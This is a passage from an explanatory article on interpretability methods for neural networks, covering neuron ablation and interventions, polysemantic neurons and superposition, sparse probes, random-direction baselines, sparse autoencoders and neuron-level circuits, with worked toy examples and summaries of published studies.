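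The shifts were also very large. With a multiplier of 8, the top-ranked neuron's activation moves toward the other gender's average by eight times the difference between the two averages. Antverg and Belinkov chose this value because smaller ones changed the gender too rarely and larger ones caused more unrelated errors. The result is good evidence that these neurons can influence the gender of the predicted word, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them when their activations are in the normal range.

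### Neurons for personality traits

An intervention can also change a probe's output without changing the model's behavior. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared the two in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, each of which measures one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, and asked it to name the trait.

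They ranked the neurons for each trait by average precision, using each neuron's activation at the end of the statement. They then tried to make a statement about one trait look like a statement about another. To do this, they set the top 30% of neurons for the target trait to their 99th percentile, which a neuron exceeds on only 1% of inputs, and set the top 30% for the true trait to their 1st percentile.

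When they did this in layer 16, the reading of a linear probe on that layer usually changed to the target trait. For some traits, this happened in over 80% of cases. Raising the target's neurons accounted for most of the effect. Lowering the true trait's neurons, without raising any others, mostly changed the reading to a trait other than the target. This is roughly what we would expect if lowering those neurons erased the true trait and left the probe to output one of the other four.

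The model's own answer was much harder to change. Intervening only in layer 16 almost never produced the target answer. Intervening in the top 30% of neurons across the whole model produced it in up to about half of cases. Extraversion was the easiest to produce, and when the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality, the answer often changed to extraversion instead.

The intervention strongly changed the probe's reading but only partly changed the model's answers. Harada and Hamada describe these answers as generation, but the model only chose one label from a list. The experiment doesn't show whether changing the same neurons would make the model write in a more extraverted way, or even talk about extraversion in ordinary text.

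The strong effect on the probe is also not very surprising. Harada and Hamada chose neurons that separated the 60 statements, and those neurons feed directly into the activations that the probe had learned to separate. Large changes to these neurons should therefore change the probe's output, whether or not later layers use the same information.

It's also doubtful that the selected neurons are specific to their traits. The five lists each contain 30% of the neurons, or 150% in total, so some neurons must be on more than one list. Harada and Hamada don't describe a test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the change comes from disturbing such a large part of the model.

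### What it means if nothing changes

If removing a neuron has no effect, the network may not use it, or another neuron may do the same job. Suppose a network contains two copies of neuron A and answers "yes" when the sum of their outputs is above 0.5. Removing one copy changes nothing, so someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both makes the network answer "no" to everything.

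Training can encourage such copies. Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random share of the neurons at each step, so a network that relies on a single neuron for something important will often fail. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost very little accuracy on their training images until a larger share of neurons was removed than dropout had switched off. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing any one filter from that layer did much less damage to single classes, but removing filters from the layer before it did more.

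*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also attributes some of a network's robustness to features that several neurons share. The amount of sharing may differ between classes. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed a random half of the first layer's filters from a network for handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by 30.9 points for one class and by 0.4 for another. The second class may need fewer filters, or more of its filters may have substitutes.

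Later parts of a network can also compensate for a change, which Harada and Hamada suggest is one reason their interventions had so little effect on the model's answers. To find neurons that can replace each other, researchers can remove them in groups, as Bau and colleagues did. Researchers should also measure the specific behaviour the neurons might support, because a drop in accuracy on youth hostels can be too small to notice in an average over 365 types of scene.

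### What it means if the output changes

Removing enough neurons will damage any network, whatever those neurons encode. Two controls help separate general damage from an effect specific to the concept. The first is to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, preferably ones that are about as active as the selected neurons. The second is to measure the effect on other concepts. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman used both controls in their search for emotion neurons.

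Neither control rules out that the network is reacting to activations that never occurred in training. Even a neuron's mean can be such a value. D's mean is 10, for example, but its activation is always 6 or 14. Researchers can instead give the neuron its activation from another real input, but that activation may never occur together with those of the other neurons. In the four-neuron network, D is 14 only in bright light and B is 8 only in dim light, so the two values never occur together. Harada and Hamada used values that each neuron does reach, but probably no sentence brings so many neurons to their 99th percentile at once.

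One remedy is to copy the activations of several neurons together from one real input. Copying B and D from a positive into a negative gives the network a normal combination of activations and changes its answer to "yes". Copying A has no effect. To check that the change is specific to the concept, researchers can also copy B and D from another negative with different lighting, which should leave the answer at "no".

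Shifting a neuron's activation can change a network's answers as intended even if the network doesn't normally use the neuron that way. Suppose the next layer also adds the activation of a fifth neuron, E, to B − D, but E is 0 on every real input. Setting E to 10 makes the network answer "yes" to everything, although E has never contributed to an answer. Removing E while the network processes ordinary inputs would reveal this, because the answers wouldn't change. The evidence that a network uses a neuron is much stronger when removing the neuron impairs the behaviour on ordinary inputs and shifting its activation within its normal range changes the behaviour in the expected direction.

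## Concepts spread over many neurons

In the four-neuron network, the next layer gets the concept from the difference between B and D, not from any single neuron. If trained networks often store concepts this way, researchers would do better to look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, than for "the bus neuron". A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight isn't zero.

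### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as being in French. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap. Polysemantic neurons and superposition often occur together, but a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a rotation.

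Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features. A bus adds (1, 0) to the two activations and a dog adds (0, 1), so each neuron stands for one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, a bus adds (0.71, 0.71) and a dog adds (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so no information is lost. Multiplying the sum of the two activations by 0.71 recovers the bus, and multiplying the second minus the first by 0.71 recovers the dog, even if the picture contains both. This isn't superposition, because the layer doesn't store more features than it has neurons.

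Such rotations are more likely in some parts of the network than in others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" only for values that come directly after a nonlinear step such as ReLU. That step acts on each neuron separately, so features that share a neuron interfere with each other, which favors lining features up with neurons during training. The output of a whole layer has no such step, and the network could work just as well with that output rotated. By this definition, the 768 "neurons" per layer in many studies of BERT aren't neurons, and there is less reason to expect any one of them to mean something.

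Superposition can also occur when each feature is stored in a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, for a total of 200 features. Later layers could still distinguish the two features that share a neuron, because other activations would show whether the text is code or a novel.

### Three features in two neurons

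A hypothetical example shows how overlapping features affect the standard scores. Two neurons, U and V, store three features, and each picture in the probing dataset contains at most one of these features.

| Pictures | Number | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| None of these | 700 | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives each neuron's difference in means and AUROC for each concept, and the weights (up to scale) of a linear probe on both neurons.

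| Concept | U: difference | U: AUROC | V: difference | V: AUROC | Probe weights on U, V | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.89 | 0.94 | −0.22 | 0.39 | 1, −1 | 1 |
| Dog | −0.22 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.94 | −1, 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Half of the pictures that activate U show lamps, so its precision for buses is only 50%. A researcher looking for buses would find U, with an AUROC of 0.94, and might call it a bus neuron unless they also checked its precision or tested lamps.

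The probe detects all three concepts perfectly. V never fires on buses, but the probe's bus direction gives it a weight as large as U's because a high V rules out lamps. Similarly, D had a weight because the probe used it to cancel the lighting.

The arrangement fails when features occur together. A picture with both a bus and a dog would set U and V to 1, just as a picture of a lamp would, and no decoder could tell the two apart. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

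A shared neuron can also score much better on one measure than on another. Shi and colleagues analyse one neuron that is 1 when only the first of two independent features is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The best linear prediction of either feature from this neuron explains only half of the feature's variance, however rare the features are. But if each feature occurs in a tenth of inputs, the neuron's AUROC for the first is 0.955. A neuron can therefore correlate only modestly with a feature even when a threshold on its activation nearly always shows whether the feature is present.

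### Sparse probes in seven language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for both kinds of storage in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They probed for over 100 features, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people.

The researchers used k-sparse probes, which read only k neurons, with k ranging from 256 down to 1. They started with the neurons whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then trained a probe on these neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and retrained until k neurons remained. For small k, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best group among the candidates. Their main score was F1, which combines precision and recall.

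In the middle layers, single neurons were active almost exclusively on French text, on code in the language Go, or on patent documents. When the researchers fixed the French neuron at zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the prediction error on French text rose by an average of 8%, and other text was nearly unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. How well a single neuron detects a concept is therefore a poor guide to how much a large model depends on that neuron.

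The researchers are cautious about calling even these neurons monosemantic, which would mean that each responds to exactly one feature. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not fire on comments within code. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no random sample would include it.

In the early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to other pairs containing one of the same words. For each compound, they found many neurons that distinguished it from those other pairs almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, these neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron that fired for "prime factors" also fired for "International Coven". Looking only at the examples that activated this neuron most strongly would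 have missed this variety. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were the fragment "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe".

Several such neurons can together identify a phrase that none of them can identify alone. The researchers added the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security". The total separated that phrase nearly perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed, because the unrelated phrases that activate one of the neurons mostly don't activate the other two. Two-word phrases suit this kind of sharing because only one can end at any given token.

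This is good evidence that early neurons are polysemantic and that some features are spread over several of them. The evidence for superposition is less direct, because superposition requires more features than neurons, and Shi and colleagues point out that the study didn't count the features. Gurnee and colleagues consider it evident that models have more features than neurons; GPT-3, for example, probably encodes information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). They grant that their 2023 results might miss something important about larger models.

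The choice of negatives made a score misleading here too. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the negatives were random tokens. But fewer than half of the things that activated it were paper titles. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

### What accuracy at different values of k can show

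Plotting a probe's accuracy against k shows how many neurons the probe needs to separate the positives from the negatives. For lamps, the best single neuron has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. With both neurons, F1 is 1. A curve that starts low and rises steeply means no single neuron is a good detector but a small group is.

That result doesn't establish superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give two other explanations, both of which involve neurons that each have one clear meaning:

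- *A union*: the concept "athlete" may correspond to separate neurons for different sports. If three neurons each cover a third of the athletes and never fire on anyone else, F1 is 0.5 with one neuron, 0.8 with two and 1 with three.
- *An intersection*: the concept "living female soccer player" may correspond to neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Each neuron alone would have many false alarms, but the three together would have none.

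Researchers can recognise a union by checking which neurons fire together, since each athlete activates only one of the sport neurons. The same check can't distinguish an intersection from superposition, because the neurons fire together in both. In the two-neuron case, a lamp produces the same activations we would expect if "lamp" meant "bus and dog".

Many neurons may carry a feature even when the curve is already high at k = 1. For the compound words, each of the best 50 neurons in a layer had a high F1 score by itself. A sparse probe picks one and may leave out others that repeat its information, although the network may use many of them to protect the feature from interference. A rising curve can result from adding many weakly informative neurons, as may have happened with the randomly chosen BERT neurons that predicted parts of speech. The plot should therefore include random groups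 of the same size for comparison.

Comparing curves across model sizes has similar problems. On average, probes of larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to reach the same performance, especially for programming languages and facts about people. The number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and some simple features, such as capitalisation, took fewer neurons in the smallest models, perhaps because larger models divide features more finely. A large model could have separate neurons for capitals in abbreviations, in code and in shouting, so a probe for "all capitals" would need more neurons even though each one had become more specific.

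### Random directions as a baseline

People often judge a neuron by its top examples, but the top examples for a random direction can also have something in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared neurons with random directions in a network trained on handwritten digits. The images furthest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, for example, and those along another shared a round stroke at the top. The paper concludes that single neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer of such a network represents.

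In the two-neuron case, for example, suppose U and V get random weights and we take the 100 pictures with the highest totals. If both weights are positive, all 100 are lamps. If only U's weight is positive, they are all buses, and if only V's is, they are all dogs. Three quarters of random directions therefore have uniform top examples. The pictures look alike because similar pictures have similar activations, not because the direction is special.

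To show that neurons are special, researchers need to test random directions from the same layer using the same procedure, number of candidates, inputs and raters. Showing that a neuron's top examples look more alike than randomly picked inputs isn't enough. Gurnee and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for the compound words. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, scored the resulting coordinates with 1-sparse probes, and compared the best 50 with the best 50 neurons. The neurons detected the compound words better. Neurons can therefore separate positives from negatives better than random directions, even where top examples show no difference between the two.

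The same baseline applies to directions found by an algorithm. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defines a score for any direction as the average similarity between the images that activate it most. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports that the activations of related images lie much closer to a learned "concept vector" than to the direction of a neuron. But a vector fitted to a group of images will tend to lie close to their activations, so a fair comparison needs images that were not used in the fitting.

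### Searching for features without labels

A probe can only find a concept that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions without labels. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Record the activations h of one layer on many inputs.
2. Compute how active each dictionary entry is: z = ReLU(Rh + b). R contains the weights that detect each entry, and b shifts the thresholds.
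3. Rebuild the activations: ĥ = Wz + c. W contains one direction of length 1 for each entry, and c is a constant.
4. Adjust R, W, b and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σz, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most entries at zero.

There are usually far more entries than neurons. For the two-neuron case, three are enough (leaving their directions unscaled to keep the numbers simple):

bus = ReLU(U − V), dog = ReLU(V − U), lamp = ReLU(U + V − 1).

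Each entry is 1 on its own pictures and 0 on all others. Together, the entries rebuild the activations exactly, because U = bus + lamp and V = dog + lamp. The autoencoder could also represent a lamp as a bus plus a dog. If each direction has length 1, that adds 2 to the penalty, while a separate lamp entry adds 1.41, so training favours the separate entry.

The same preference can produce entries that don't match the network's features. Suppose the layer stores only buses and dogs, and many pictures contain both. The penalty then favours a separate entry for "bus with dog", and the bus entry stops activating whenever a dog is present. Researchers call this absorption. The bus entry would have low recall, even though the network represents every bus. Shi and colleagues describe a newer design that trains each nested part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations on its own. In a test on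 the first letters of words, it lowered a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05.

Dictionary entries have no names, so researchers match them to human concepts with the same averages, detection scores, probes and written descriptions that they use for neurons. These methods have the same weaknesses here. The difference in means still picks up anything else that distinguishes the two groups, and a dictionary with a million entries offers many more chances of an accidental match than a layer with a few thousand neurons. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training found the network's own features, unless it clearly beats that baseline.

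### Dictionary entries against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionary entries make it easier to detect concepts. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball, and recorded activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average activation differed most between yes and no examples, and trained an L1-regularized probe on them. The competing methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, had access to all the model activations.

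To avoid choosing the best autoencoder with hindsight, the researchers selected whichever method did best on a validation set for each task. They then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the options raised AUROC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes slightly lowered average test AUROC.

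Autoencoders gave no advantage on average when training data were poor, although relying on a few meaningful entries might be expected to leave less room for fitting chance patterns. This held for each condition the researchers tried, which were training sets with as few as two examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and sets with up to half of the labels corrupted. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

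The matching can go wrong. In one of those tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight entries with the largest difference in means included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant entry raised AUROC by 0.024 when the test sentences were in another language. In a task about politicians, the paper reports that using fewer than eight entries increased AUROC by 0.077, but it probably means "decreased", because it concludes that the task needs all eight.

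The study compares dictionary entries with probes that read all the activations, so it doesn't show whether an entry is better than a single neuron. It also gives the other methods labels for the concept being tested, while the main purpose of an autoencoder is to find concepts nobody has thought to label. But for a concept with labels, the evidence favours the simpler method. Mueller and colleagues reach the same conclusion from several benchmarks, including AxBench (2025). These suggest that sparse autoencoders are generally worse than probes or the difference in means at representing or changing a known concept.

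### Concepts that occur together

Any method can confuse a concept with another that often appears with it, as the difference in means did with the lighting. Mueller and colleagues tested this with their sentences generated from grammar rules. They made pairs of concepts more correlated in the training data and checked whether a method still found each concept.

Probes matched the true labels best until the correlation reached about 0.9, though their performance was steady only up to 0.5 and then worsened. One type of autoencoder still performed well at a correlation of 1. It learns from the differences between pairs of sentences in which concepts change, rather than from single sentences.

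Each concept was spread over many dictionary entries, even though most entries were informative about only one concept. The performance of sparse probes typically levelled off at about ten entries. A dictionary with mostly specific entries can therefore still have no single entry that captures "past tense" on its own.

The researchers then tested whether changing an entry changed only its concept. They took the entry that correlated best with a concept, set it to five times its highest activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. They divided the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on the values of all other concepts. Across two models and three types of autoencoder, the average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the unintended effects together were larger than the intended one, partly because they were summed over seven to nine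 values. Even so, at a ratio of 0.3, each unintended effect would average about 0.4 times the intended one.

Changing two entries at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the spillover must come from each entry affecting several concepts by itself rather than from interference between entries. An entry can respond specifically to one concept and still affect others when changed. Some of the spillover may come from using activations far outside the normal range. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that the entries that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

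### The case for neurons as units

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) also splits a polysemantic neuron into directions, but it uses only the model's weights and doesn't train a dictionary. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the model's output table shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely. For neurons with one clear meaning, a few related words tend to stand out sharply. The method therefore looks for a direction close to the neuron's weights that makes a few words stand out as much as possible. It then ignores those words and searches again, up to 50 times.

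Researchers tested the directions by having a language model describe each one and write examples that did and didn't fit the description. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more for 71% and 58% of the directions. The best results from autoencoder entries were 49% and 46%, and a random baseline reached 25% and 20%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, because they were trained to reconstruct activations, not to break down the weights of single neurons.

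Arora and colleagues make a broader case for neurons. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour, and compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of dictionary entries. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B has to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". The measure m is the model's score for the right form minus its score for the wrong one, and

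faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

To measure m(circuit), the researchers held every neuron outside the circuit at its mean, and for m(nothing) they held all neurons at their means. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also tried fixing only the circuit's neurons at their means. If the circuit includes everything that matters, m should then fall to m(nothing).

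The researchers argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the outputs of a layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that contains neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' sense. Using the activations inside the MLP, directly after the nonlinear step, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. To rank neurons, the researchers multiplied each neuron's change between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects m. With a better estimate of that effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and neuron circuits became as small and faithful as those made of dictionary entries. Using neurons also avoids the error that arises when an autoencoder fails to rebuild part of the activations.

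A second test used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers found 257 neurons that strongly affected the answer and selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for outputting a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the top answer was still a state capital, but of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, varying one neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

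These results make neurons a reasonable unit for tracing how a model performs a task, but they don't show that each concept has its own neuron. The researchers selected neurons for their effect on one narrow task, and a neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" may have an unrelated function in other sentences. A small circuit of polysemantic neurons would produce the same results. Similarly, the three "social security" neurons identify that phrase together, although each also responds to many other phrases.
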